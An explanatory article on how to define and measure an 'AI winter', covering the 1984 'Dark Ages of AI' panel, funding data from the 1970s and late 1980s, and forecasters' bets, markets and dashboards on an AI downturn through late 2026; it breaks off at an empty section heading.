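# How to measure an AI winter: investment, research grants, PhD enrolment, hiring and company counts as indicators

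## What is an AI winter, and what must a measurable definition specify?

An AI winter is a sustained, broad fall in funding for artificial intelligence (AI), work on it and interest in it. Histories of the field usually count two, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, but *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a computing history column in Communications of the ACM, argues that the first never happened and the second lasted two decades. Its evidence for the long second winter includes how often books mentioned artificial intelligence, which was still falling in 2010, and the lack of any Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for AI work between 1995 and 2010. Someone who looked at research budgets instead might well choose different dates.

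Forecasters want a more precise definition of an AI winter. If one person puts the chance of a winter at 5% and another at 40%, they may be picturing different events. Nobody can score their forecasts or settle a bet between them until they agree which data to use to decide whether a winter has happened. Turning a vague idea into a statement that can be checked against named data is usually called operationalisation.

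In late 2026 AI was expanding fast. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). *Global venture funding hits $750B, AI companies raised $519B so far* (Dominguez, 2026), published in an investors' newsletter, reports that AI companies raised $519 billion of the $750 billion in venture capital invested worldwide in the first three quarters. At the same time, AI shares were falling steeply.

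### The 1984 panel

The term "AI winter" comes from an earlier boom, in the early 1980s, when new companies were selling expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) and large corporations were rushing to set up AI groups. Japan's government was funding the Fifth Generation, an ambitious computing project. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which used self-driving vehicles as a test case. At its 1984 meeting in Austin, Texas, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI". The transcript was published under the same title (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985).

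Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened the panel with a worst case, set five years ahead:

- The Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its autonomous vehicles do not work.
- The Fifth Generation project leads nowhere and the Japanese government gets out of computing.
- Every start-up fails.
- Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all the other large companies lose interest.
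- Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI.
- Researchers hurriedly give their projects other names.

McDermott added that some people already called this condition the "AI Winter", though he did not think it, or even a milder version of it, was very likely. The phrase echoed "nuclear winter", the global cooling that some scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

His list is close to a usable definition because it has a date, it names institutions, and a stranger could check most of the events. But it uses the words "every", "all" and "anything", so a single surviving start-up would make the scenario false. Communications of the ACM nonetheless concludes that by the end of the decade the collapse was happening "just as described", while also reporting that DARPA's work on speech recognition went well and that AI funding in South Korea rose. A strict scorer and a historian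 could therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same record. The obvious fix is to set thresholds, such as requiring half the start-ups to fail instead of all of them.

Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA on the panel, described three gentler possibilities. The upsurge might continue. There might be a shakeout, in which the number of firms in an industry falls sharply though its output may still be growing. Or disillusionment might set the field back four or five years. He expected a shakeout among machine makers and expert-system companies, with government funding holding steady or increasing. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University thought there might be an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink a little rather than burst.

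Ohlander's idea of a retreat to an earlier level is less precise than it sounds, because it covers very different falls. Going back four years means losing 52% of a budget that has grown by 20% a year, but 94% of one that has doubled every year.

### Disappointment, share prices, funding and progress

People use "AI winter" loosely to mean disappointment with the technology, a fall in share prices, a fall in funding or a slowdown in technical progress. These often happen together, but not always, so a definition that mixes them will give confused results.

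In the autumn of 2025, disappointment with AI coincided with forecasts of higher spending. *We're not in an 'AI winter'* (Goldman, 2025) described corporate projects stuck at the pilot stage and buyers who questioned what they were getting for their money. At the same time, the research firm Gartner forecast that worldwide AI spending would grow from nearly $1.5 trillion in 2025 to more than $2 trillion in 2026.

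The 1984 panel disagreed mainly about whether disappointment leads to a loss of funding. Roger Schank of Yale thought it would. He argued that companies were filling their AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. The groups would produce less than their employers hoped, and company presidents would then complain to senior officials at the Defense Department. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had designed one of the most successful expert systems, doubted that last step. He thought buyers with inflated hopes would become better informed and would keep paying as long as a reasonable fraction of the systems proved useful. Schank's prediction was closer to what happened that time. According to Communications of the ACM, the expert-system market failed because companies struggled to build the skills to use the software. The 2025 episode looks more like McDermott's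 account. Disappointment may therefore lead to a winter, but it is poor evidence that one has begun.

Share prices gave a much stronger signal in November 2026. The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy US share index, lost 10% in a week, and AFP's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) put the drop on Friday 20 November alone at 5.28%. Nvidia reported its doubled revenue that same week. Spending plans had also been rising. In late October, *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reported projections that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle would invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Part of the selling had little to do with the technology. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) cited fears of tougher regulation after the Democrats' win in the midterm elections, and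 expectations that interest rates would stay high.

A crash in share prices can still lead to a crash in funding. Projections from October describe intentions, which can change. Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania* (2026) traced the sell-off to early October, when several companies in the data-centre business delayed or withdrew their share offerings, and found that borrowing had become more expensive even for Meta. The big cloud companies once paid for AI out of their own profits. By 2026 most of them were spending more cash than they took in, as Croucher noted from a European Central Bank review, so they depended more on lenders' confidence. AI shares fell again in early December after news that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was behind its internal revenue targets, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).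 By then, the fall in share prices had not visibly caused a funding crash.

Funding can also fall while the science advances. Speech recognition improved under the Strategic Computing Initiative even as DARPA scaled the programme back, a decision due partly to disappointing results from other projects and partly to federal budget cuts. Research on neural networks, the ancestors of today's systems, continued through the years of reduced funding under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition".

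Schank described the reverse in 1984: a well-funded field with little new science. A DARPA representative had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on, and a former student had told him that the conference had no content. Talented people were leaving to build products. This evidence is anecdotal, and Schank had no count of discoveries to support it, but it shows why funding figures cannot be used to measure scientific progress.

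### The choices in a definition

A definition of an AI winter needs more than precision. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) cites Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, in which 52% expected at least one of the largest providers of AI infrastructure to announce a spending cut within six months. That event has a deadline and anyone could check it, but it would not amount to a winter, because one company can cut spending while its rivals increase theirs.

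The most important choice in a definition is which series to measure, because venture capital, research grants, hiring, student numbers and capital expenditure (what companies spend on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) may not move together. Ma reported that in October 2026 the largest technology companies were raising their capital spending while the "neoclouds", smaller firms that rent out AI chips, faced soaring borrowing costs and possible cutbacks. An observer who tracked only neoclouds would have seen signs of a downturn that did not appear in total spending.

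A measurable definition must also specify what counts as AI. An audience member at the 1984 panel, from one of the fifty largest US companies, said that colleagues were already replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop the term "AI". If enough companies do that, a count of projects with AI in the title will fall even though the work continues. During a boom, groups with little AI expertise adopt the label, so the same count overstates the amount of AI work.

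A measurable definition must also specify which countries it covers. AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, during what English-language histories call a winter. The same year can therefore count as a winter in the United States but not in South Korea. A world total will mostly follow whichever country spends the most.

Inflation can also hide a fall in funding. Suppose annual AI funding stays at $100 billion for five years while prices rise by 3.5% a year, the rate that US consumers expected for the next twelve months in a survey reported by the Associated Press in December 2026. Funding would be unchanged in nominal terms (the dollars of each year) but would have fallen by 16% in real terms (after correction for inflation).

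Depth needs a number, and the standard one is the drawdown, the percentage by which a series stands below its highest earlier value:

drawdown = (highest earlier value − current value) ÷ highest earlier value

At its October 2026 high, the Nasdaq was up 18.7% on the year, and on 20 November it was down a little over 2%, according to Institutional Investor. If the index began the year at 100, it fell from 118.7 to about 98, a drawdown of roughly 17%. Comparing only the start of the year with 20 November would show a loss of about 2%. Drawdown also doesn't capture stalled growth. A series that grows by half every year and then stops growing has a drawdown of zero, however much the stop hurts companies that had planned on more growth.

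A winter differs from a bad month in how long it lasts. The Nasdaq's slide took weeks, and a partial rebound followed within days. A rule that requires two years below some threshold would ignore such episodes, but nobody could declare a winter until two years after it began.

A definition must also specify how many series have to fall. McDermott's scenario required all of its conditions. A quorum rule is looser and requires only a set number of the listed conditions, perhaps three out of five. Ohlander's shakeout, with companies failing and government money rising, would meet one condition but probably not three.

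Finally, the definition must specify whether the cause of the decline matters. McDermott had in mind a particular sequence, in which the technology fails to deliver and a backlash follows. Requiring that sequence keeps the definition close to what most people mean by the term, but somebody then has to judge why investors left, and the November 2026 sell-off shows how many reasons can apply at once. If the definition leaves out cause, anyone can check it against the figures, but it will also count a collapse in AI funding caused by a war or a general recession.

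### Early signals, late signals and wrong ones

An indicator is a regularly published number that people use as evidence about something they cannot measure directly. Leading indicators turn before the condition they are meant to show, and lagging indicators turn after it. The invented figures below cover eight years of an AI industry, with drawdowns in brackets. Suppose everyone later agrees that a winter ran from year 6 to year 8.

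| Year | Share prices | Funding | PhD enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 120 | 105 |
| 3 | 100 (33%) | 130 | 115 |
| 4 | 200 | 160 | 125 |
| 5 | 120 (40%) | 200 | 140 |
| 6 | 90 (55%) | 120 (40%) | 150 |
| 7 | 80 (60%) | 90 (55%) | 135 (10%) |
| 8 | 100 (50%) | 80 (60%) | 105 (30%) |

A test might signal a winter whenever a drawdown reaches 30%. Funding gives the signal in year 6, on time. Share prices give it in year 5, a year early, and enrolment only in year 8, when the winter is nearly over. Share prices also give a false alarm in year 3, when no winter follows. Ma mentions numerous actual cases in recent years when markets wrongly suggested that the AI boom was about to end.

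Raising the threshold to 50% removes the false alarm, but share prices then give no early warning, funding signals a year late, and enrolment produces a miss, meaning it gives no signal during a real winter. Keeping the threshold at 30% but requiring it to be met for two consecutive years also removes the false alarm, but it delays the signals by a year, to year 6 for share prices and year 7 for funding.

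No setting removes both kinds of error for every series, and there is little evidence to judge by in the middle of a fall. As Croucher wrote of November 2026, "a structural correction and a passing panic look alike in real time." A lender who wants early warning may accept several false alarms, while two people settling a bet can wait for the later figures.

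## How have forecasters and bettors defined an AI downturn?

Since 2018, people have made forecasts, and sometimes bets, using at least six definitions of an AI downturn. Several of these definitions ended up measuring something rather different from the intended event.

### Investment falling by half

In 2023 an AI governance researcher defined an AI winter as a drawdown of at least 50% in annual global AI investment, and put the chance of one by 2030 at 5%. The forecast appeared in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many forecasters and AI safety researchers write. The researcher was answering William Eden, who had argued that AI looked like a classic bubble because the systems were too unreliable to earn much money. The researcher thought a loss of excitement should not count as a winter unless funding also fell.

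This definition sets how large the fall must be but not how long it must last, so one bad year would be enough. It also doesn't specify which data to use or whether to correct for inflation. A single giant deal could decide the result. If annual investment rises from $100 billion to $250 billion because one company raises an enormous sum, then falls to $120 billion the next year, the drawdown is 52%, although investors are putting in more than before the jump.

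A commenter made the more basic objection that investment can fall sharply without causing a winter. Investment in internet companies probably fell by more than half after the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, but internet use grew every year, and the commenter would not call 2002 to 2010 an "internet winter". The commenter gave this definition a more than 30% chance of being met, but thought an "AI autumn" was more likely, with steady investment, slower advances and fading hype.

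The researcher agreed that investment could halve without a real AI winter, and explained that the definition was deliberately lenient. If even the lenient version has only a 5% chance, a stricter version must have less. This argument works as long as every real winter includes a fall of at least half, but it is less informative the higher the estimate is. Someone who accepts the commenter's 30% learns only that the chance of a real winter is below 30%. The two could have agreed on the chance of a real winter and still answered the stated question with 5% and 30%.

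On the forecasting site Metaculus, 74 forecasters predicted the level of investment rather than a fall in it. Their median forecasts for worldwide investment in AI companies were $634 billion in 2025 and $1.89 trillion in 2032, both in 2021 dollars. The medians imply growth of about 17% a year, but they do not rule out a winter in between, since investment could halve in 2028 and recover by 2032.

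### Staff at DeepMind

In 2019 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with future technologies, asked speakers at its Vision Weekend for topics on which the audience could make one-year forecasts. Robin Hanson, an economist who had argued that the AI boom of the 2010s resembled earlier ones, suggested a 20% fall in the number of employees at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. When a blog post presented this as his prediction, he replied that it was only a topic. He had picked it because anyone could check it within a year and because it was relevant to his wider argument.

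One reader, who put the chance below 15%, calculated that a 20% cut would mean about 170 people. Others disagreed about what such a cut would show, which the headcount alone could not settle. Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder who led DeepMind's applied work, was leaving for Google, so DeepMind might shed applied staff and concentrate on research. One reader thought that such a cut would be poor evidence of a wider decline. Another thought it was what to expect in a winter, because companies try the fashionable method in every industry during a boom and go back to looking for new methods when it disappoints.

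One laboratory's headcount also depends on its owner. Another reader pointed out that Google had plenty of cash and could keep DeepMind growing while the rest of the field shrank. A reorganisation can also raise headcount without any change in the amount of AI research, as happened in 2023 when Google merged DeepMind with its own Brain team.

Peter McCluskey, an investor who wrote the blog post about Hanson's topic, gave a 10% chance that AI overall would clearly decline over the next five years or so, a 40% chance that it clearly would not, and a 50% chance that the answer would be ambiguous. His evidence was mixed. He guessed that hype aimed at the general public had peaked, and he saw signs of boom and bust in conference attendance. Venture funding seemed to have levelled off after two years of growth, but he expected revenue from self-driving cars to rise for a decade.

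McCluskey's forecast would become 60% if a judge had to score every ambiguous outcome as a decline, and 10% if the judge had to score them all as no decline. Few pieces of evidence about AI could have moved his forecast by that much. On his blog, Bayesian Investor, he also said he would bet that AI researchers would spend more on computing power in 2024 than in 2019. This narrower prediction is much easier to judge, but it covers only part of what he was asking about.

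In another set of questions, forecasters predicted whether people would commonly call some future period an AI winter, with no threshold to meet. This definition matches ordinary usage, but it depends on the judgment of commentators and historians, who still disagree about the 1970s.

### A bet on revenue

Remmelt Ellen, who wants to organise communities to resist AI companies, and Marcus Abramovitch, a market trader and forecaster, made a bet in 2025 on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Under the terms that Remmelt and Marcus published, Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash, and Marcus pays $25,000 if there is one. A crash means that at least two of these three conditions hold:

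- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Annual revenue at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is below $400 million for 2025 or 2026.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the fourth quarter of 2026.

At these stakes, the bet is fair if the chance of a crash is 5,000 ÷ 30,000, or 16.7%. Remmelt put his chance of winning at roughly one in four, which gave him an expected gain of $2,500. Marcus put Remmelt's chance at about 4%, which gave Marcus an expected gain of $3,800. He attributed most of that 4% to accidents such as fraud or internal turmoil at one of the companies. Requiring two conditions gives some protection against such accidents, because the collapse of a single laboratory would not be enough to count as a crash.

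None of the conditions is now close to being met. Polymarket's page for a similar bet, *AI bubble burst by...?*, gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as roughly $13 billion, which is eight times the threshold. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar wrote in *Why $650 billion in AI investment is not a bubble* that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had become a $3 billion business on its own by early 2026. In October, Henrikh (2026) reported in *Is AI a bubble?* that Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the latest quarter was $89.0 billion, more than ten times the threshold. With less than a month left, Marcus is almost certain to win.

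The conditions became harder to meet as the industry grew. When the two made the bet, a commenter estimated that it required AI companies' revenue to fall by at least half. By the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue would have had to fall by 90%. Under a drawdown rule, the trigger would have risen with revenue. A 50% fall from $89.0 billion would have set it at $44.5 billion, five times the figure in the bet. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had more than doubled over the previous year, so even that fall would have returned it only to about its level a year earlier.

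The conditions also fit poorly with Remmelt's forecast. He expected a crash by 2029, three years after the bet ends, and thought it would most plausibly come from a fall in investment, while revenue from AI model subscriptions might largely hold up. In his account, OpenAI and Anthropic would keep losing $5 billion or more a year until investors refused to cover the losses. Companies would then build fewer data centres and buy fewer chips from Nvidia.

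If events had followed that course before the end of 2026, Remmelt could still have lost. A collapse in Nvidia's revenue would have met only one condition. To win, he also needed the revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic to collapse, and he thought their subscription income might survive. He thought such a collapse could happen if customers cancelled subscriptions in a recession or switched to cheaper models, but that is a different cause from investors losing patience. Even if customers had left in October 2026, that year's revenue would still have included nine months of earlier sales.

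Remmelt first proposed conditions closer to his own view, such as AI falling below 30% of venture capital deal activity. Marcus wanted to exclude declines caused by interest rates, tariffs or the wider market. He also worried that one large funding round at a company such as SpaceX or Stripe could distort a measure based on the amount raised.

Marcus and Remmelt considered the share of AI companies among start-ups backed by Y Combinator, an investment programme, but disagreed about whether it would be an early or late sign of a downturn. Marcus thought Y Combinator's staff would notice a change quickly and adjust. Remmelt thought Y Combinator was at the centre of the hype and would be among the last to adjust.

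They also discussed a valuation of Anthropic below $30 billion. Remmelt feared that its executives would avoid selling shares at a lower price unless they had no choice, much as homeowners wait out a slump in house prices. The valuation would then stay high on paper after investors had lost interest. The threshold would also now be very hard to reach. In November 2026, traders in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave about a two-in-three chance that the company would be worth between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion when it went public, at least fifty times the threshold.

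Remmelt called the final conditions a compromise and a "rather indirect" way of capturing his view. He had asked for long odds and acknowledged a trade-off. His $5,000 is therefore weak evidence of how likely he thought an investment crash was.

### A market mostly about share prices

Polymarket lets people buy shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 12 cents implies a chance of about 12%. Its market on the AI bubble opened on 19 November 2025. The AI industry counts as having suffered a downturn if at least three of these six events occur:

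- Nvidia's shares close 50% below their all-time high.
- SOXX, a fund that holds semiconductor shares, closes 40% below its all-time high.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, stays at or below $1.00 for five consecutive days on a named index.
- Shares in TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro, all suppliers of AI hardware, close 50% below their all-time high.

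Three of the events are closely related falls in share prices. If Nvidia's shares halved, the SOXX fund and at least one of the five suppliers would probably fall steeply too. A stock market crash could therefore meet the whole test while venture investment, hiring and sales of AI products continued as before.

The supplier condition is the loosest of the three, because only one of five companies has to fall, for any reason. A company whose shares had already halved before the market opened could arguably satisfy it from the first day.

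Some of the other events could happen during a boom. For example, a rival might buy OpenAI at a very high price, or the rent for an H100 might fall because customers prefer newer chips. The test also misses trouble at companies outside the list. Polymarket describes a crash in South Korean shares in June and July 2026, linked to slower demand for the memory chips that AI systems need, but the conditions don't include any South Korean companies.

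The timing rule is hard to interpret. The three events must occur "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe". Henrikh reads this as requiring all three to fall within one 90-day period. It could also mean the 90 days before the deadline, which would begin on 2 October for the contract ending on 31 December 2026. If Nvidia's shares halved in March and the supplier and rental conditions followed in November, the result could depend on which interpretation Polymarket chose and on whether Nvidia's shares were still down in November.

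Traders have never thought the event likely soon. The tracking site Accrue shows earlier contracts, for the end of 2025 and for 31 March 2026, at 0%. The contract for the end of 2026 was at 12% in August, with $2.9 million traded across the whole market. On 23 September, Henrikh found it at 10% and the contract for the end of June 2027 at 21%. By 10 October the end-of-2026 contract had dropped to 6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). That price predates the November sell-off, so it does not show how traders reacted.

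24/7 Wall St. considered the 6% informative because traders had real money at risk. But low prices are imprecise, because someone who thought the true chance was 2% would earn at most 6 cents by betting against a downturn at 94 cents, and would have to wait almost three months for it. Prices quoted on other sites are even less reliable. Henrikh found figures from 14% to 34% for the same contract on secondary trackers in a single week.

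Henrikh argues that people misread this market because of a "definition gap". A 10% price means that traders saw a 10% chance of several severe events by a particular date, not a 10% chance that AI was in a bubble. The required falls are large. In September 2026 the main US semiconductor index lost 5.9% in one day, its worst since July, after the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. The index would need nine such days in a row, starting from its all-time high, to fall by 40%.

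He is less convincing when he says the 21% price for mid-2027 shows that the crowd's view is "not yet", because much of the difference between the two prices comes from the longer period. A 10% chance between 23 September and the end of December is about 3.2% a month. Assuming the later contract covers everything the earlier one does, the two prices imply a 12% chance of a downturn in the first half of 2027 if none happens before then. That is about 2.2% a month, so traders apparently saw a lower monthly risk after the new year.

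### Dashboards and indexes

Azhar's dashboard is meant to distinguish a healthy boom from a bubble that is about to burst. It has five gauges:

- economic strain, or AI capital expenditure as a share of GDP
- industry strain, or investment divided by AI revenue
- revenue momentum, or how fast revenue is growing
- valuation heat, or how expensive shares are compared with earnings
- funding quality, or how sound the financing is

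Each gauge can be green, amber or red. Azhar considers AI to be in a boom if no more than one gauge is red. Two reds call for caution, and three or more mean a bubble and imminent trouble. He says at least three gauges were red before the crash in every historical bubble he has studied, including railways in 1872 and telecoms in 2000.

Nolan (2025), in *AI isn’t a bubble—but it’s showing warning signs*, reported that one gauge on Azhar's dashboard, industry strain, was red in November 2025, with AI revenue covering only about a sixth of investment. The gauge turned red partly because Azhar had replaced projected revenue for 2025 with actual figures for the preceding twelve months. In a fast-growing industry, past revenue is lower than projected revenue, so this change makes strain look worse even if nothing has happened to the companies.

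By early 2026 Azhar counted no red gauges and two amber ones. Industry strain had dropped from 6.1 to 4.7 in five months, and he expected it to fall below 3 by the second quarter. By his figures, AI was still under more strain than telecoms at the peak of its bubble, which he put at just over 4, yet the gauge was no longer red. Azhar gave more weight to the direction of change, because strain was falling for AI but had risen in past bubbles. That may be reasonable, but anyone betting on the dashboard would need to know exactly when a gauge changes colour.

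A newer figure from Azhar's publication, Exponential View, looks much healthier. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, estimated at the end of November that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. This is a different measure from industry strain. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres that last five years and earns $28.6 billion a year from them. Its first-year investment is 3.5 times its revenue, which would look alarming on the strain gauge. But leaving aside running costs, the data centres cost $20 billion for each year of use, and revenue covers 143% of that.

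The result depends on how long the equipment lasts. If the same data centres wore out after three years, revenue would cover only 86% of the yearly cost. Investors disagree about how long the equipment will last. Nolan reported that Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, accused Oracle and Meta in 2025 of overestimating how long their chips would last. The 143% leaves out future data centres. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow by 64% a year to cover the ones that companies have committed to for the next two years.

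Economists at the University of Cambridge and London Business School used a language model to process some 796,000 articles from 170 years of The Economist and score the financial ones for signs of speculation. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that their method gave a 97% probability that AI was in a bubble as of September 2026, compared with 94% for the period before the dot-com crash. In the same month, Polymarket's traders put the chance of a downturn by the end of the year at 10%. Both numbers can be right, because a bubble can last for years before it bursts. The economists also found that financial writers often warn of bubbles that never come.

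Kiplinger's *The AI Boom Has a Warning System*, from October 2026, follows 13 signals that tend to appear before a technology boom turns into a bust, and reports that seven are giving warnings. A count like this depends on which signals the designer includes. Including several measures of expensive shares, for example, would count the same fact several times.

The earliest of the six definitions was also an index. Anthony (2018), in *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*, asked Metaculus users in June 2018 to forecast its value at the end of 2021. The combined forecast of the 79 people who took part was −0.632, and the result was −0.5. The published result doesn't include the formula or the list of components, and neither seems to be available elsewhere. Readers therefore can't tell whether −0.5 means a mild decline, a severe one or none at all, or whether the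 forecast error of 0.132 was large or small.

None of the definitions with known terms requires a decline to last longer than a year, and none uses research grants or student numbers.

| Definition | What it measures | Must the decline last? | Odds or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony's AI winter index, 2018 | Unknown | Unknown | −0.5 at the end of 2021 |
| Hanson's topic, 2019: DeepMind staff down 20% | People, at one firm | No, though the change is over one year | One reader put it below 15% |
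| McCluskey's question, 2019: does AI overall decline? | No fixed measure | Not stated | 10% yes, 40% no, 50% ambiguous |
| 2023 forecast: annual global AI investment down 50% | Investment | No, one year is enough | 5% by 2030 |
| Remmelt and Marcus's bet, 2025 | Revenue, at three firms | One year for OpenAI and Anthropic, one quarter for Nvidia | Marcus all but certain to win |
| Polymarket's market, 2025 | Mainly share prices, with chip rents and the fate of two firms | No, except five days for chip rents | 6% on 10 October 2026 |
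| Azhar's dashboard, 2025 | Investment, revenue, share prices and financing | No | No reds in early 2026 |

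## Would the usual indicators have detected the past AI winters?

Most of the usual indicators would have missed the AI winter of 1974–1980, and they would have given conflicting signals about the one of 1987–1993. This comparison uses the rule that a drawdown of 30% signals a winter. There is little data from the 1970s to apply it to, because AI had produced almost nothing that anyone could sell, so there was no AI industry with firms or venture capital to count. The evidence from that decade is mainly government budgets, membership lists, conference registrations and word frequencies in books.

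### Cuts and growth in the 1970s

Accounts of the first winter usually begin in 1973, when the applied mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the survey to justify withdrawing money from a single laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but opposed funding a general science of machine intelligence to unite them. Edinburgh was Britain's most important AI centre, so any data series on British AI funding would have depended heavily on that one group.

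In the United States, DARPA had paid for most AI research since the 1960s, and Congress was already pushing it towards practical work. The Mansfield Amendment, passed in 1969, limited the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. The National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a history of federal support for the field, reports that Lighthill's survey then led the department to set up its own review panel. DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI, a Californian research institute that had committed heavily to robots. It also ended a $3 million-a-year programme on speech understanding after five years and did not fund the planned follow-up.

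Sources disagree about how much funding the leading laboratories lost. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who remembered contracts of $2 million a year being "cut to almost nothing". According to the National Academies, DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much", although the agency asked for more interim reports and more tangible results. Both accounts could be right if DARPA closed some projects and enlarged others.

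Figures for DARPA's computing office fit that reading. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, call the period an "AI autumn". George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, held the office's total budget flat, but basic research's share fell from roughly 60% at the start of the decade to roughly 40%. On a flat budget, that is a fall of about 33% in basic research, enough to trigger the 30% rule. The total would have given no signal, at least before correction for inflation. These figures cover all the office's computing research, including networks, so they are only a rough guide to AI.

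Haigh looked for evidence of a wider decline and found growth. His main data are membership figures for SIGART, the AI special interest group of the ACM, a professional society for computing. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, near the end of what most accounts treat as the worst years, it had 3,500. Membership grew by about 23% a year after the Lighthill report, compared with about 19% a year before it.

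Total ACM membership, which serves as a benchmark, rose by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, or under 5% a year, so SIGART did not grow just because more people were working with computers. By 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. These figures imply that the share in 1969 was at most about one in forty.

Haigh's other series comes from Google's Ngram Viewer, which shows how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books. Use of "artificial intelligence" grew steadily from 1970 to 1980. It had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which histories usually describe as a golden age, so this series would have suggested a downturn in the wrong decade. Conference numbers also point to growth. The workshop that launched the field in 1956 had ten pioneers, and nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977.

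Joining SIGART showed interest in AI, but some members worked in other fields and only thought AI might be relevant to their work. Books attacking AI raise the Ngram count as much as books praising it, and several attacks appeared in these years. Haigh calls his two series a first step, and neither measures money.

Still, a winter is supposed to affect the whole field, whereas the known cuts were narrow. They fell hardest on a few famous laboratories, whose researchers and graduates later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Funding data from those laboratories might have indicated a winter even in years when the number of people in the field was booming.

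### Federal money in the second winter

By the mid-1980s there was much more to measure. The National Academies give federal spending on AI research with and without DARPA's Strategic Computing programme. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal AI research, without Strategic Computing | 56.6 | 94.1 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
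| All federal AI research, with Strategic Computing | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Basic AI research paid for by DARPA | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| Basic AI research paid for by civilian agencies | 12 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 26.5 | 35 |

In 1988, when the second winter had supposedly begun, federal funding fell by 4% excluding Strategic Computing and rose by 7% including it. DARPA's funding for basic research fell by 18%, but civilian agencies increased theirs by 32%, and total basic research funding rose slightly. Neither fall is close to 30%. The figures also come from a compilation published in 1992, four years after the last year they cover.

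DARPA's own cuts came later, after Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over its computing office in late 1987. He believed that machine intelligence was possible in principle, but that existing methods would not work on larger problems and a crash programme could not produce the missing ideas. He preferred to fund parallel computers, which were improving quickly.

Roland and Shiman report that the office's spending on AI and robotics fell by at least 34%, from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, so the 30% rule would have given a signal in 1989. Spending on expert systems fell 42%, from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. But Schwartz also raised the budgets for speech recognition and for a self-driving vehicle at Carnegie Mellon, and began funding research on neural networks.

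The funding cut may also have been brief. Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official who had pressed for even deeper cuts, later restored much of the money for basic AI research for 1991. A rule that required a 30% drawdown to last several years could easily have missed this cut.

Total funding for Strategic Computing fell by at least 24%, from $132 million in fiscal 1988 to less than $100 million in 1990. The programme then became hard to follow. DARPA published no annual reports on it after 1988, and Fields did not mention it by name when he testified to Congress about the budget in March 1990. An internal plan for a second phase had also removed "machine intelligence" as a separate level of the programme and placed it under "software". Anyone tracking the programme from outside would have seen the data stop, which would not have shown that funding had fallen to zero.

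For the following years, the best source is the US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994), which drew on a survey of companies and universities. It estimates that total AI research spending stayed just above $200 million a year from 1990, and that the federal government paid about $150 million a year between 1989 and 1994. Spending appears to have stagnated, and to have declined slowly after inflation.

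The two sources counted AI research differently, so this estimate can't be reliably compared with the earlier federal figures. The $150 million is 45% below the $274 million for 1988, which would be a severe winter, but only 6% below the $159 million that leaves out Strategic Computing.

DARPA's budget for basic information sciences, which included AI along with microelectronics and other computing research, shrank even later. It fell 37%, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, three years after the winter is supposed to have ended.

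### Companies, conferences and patents

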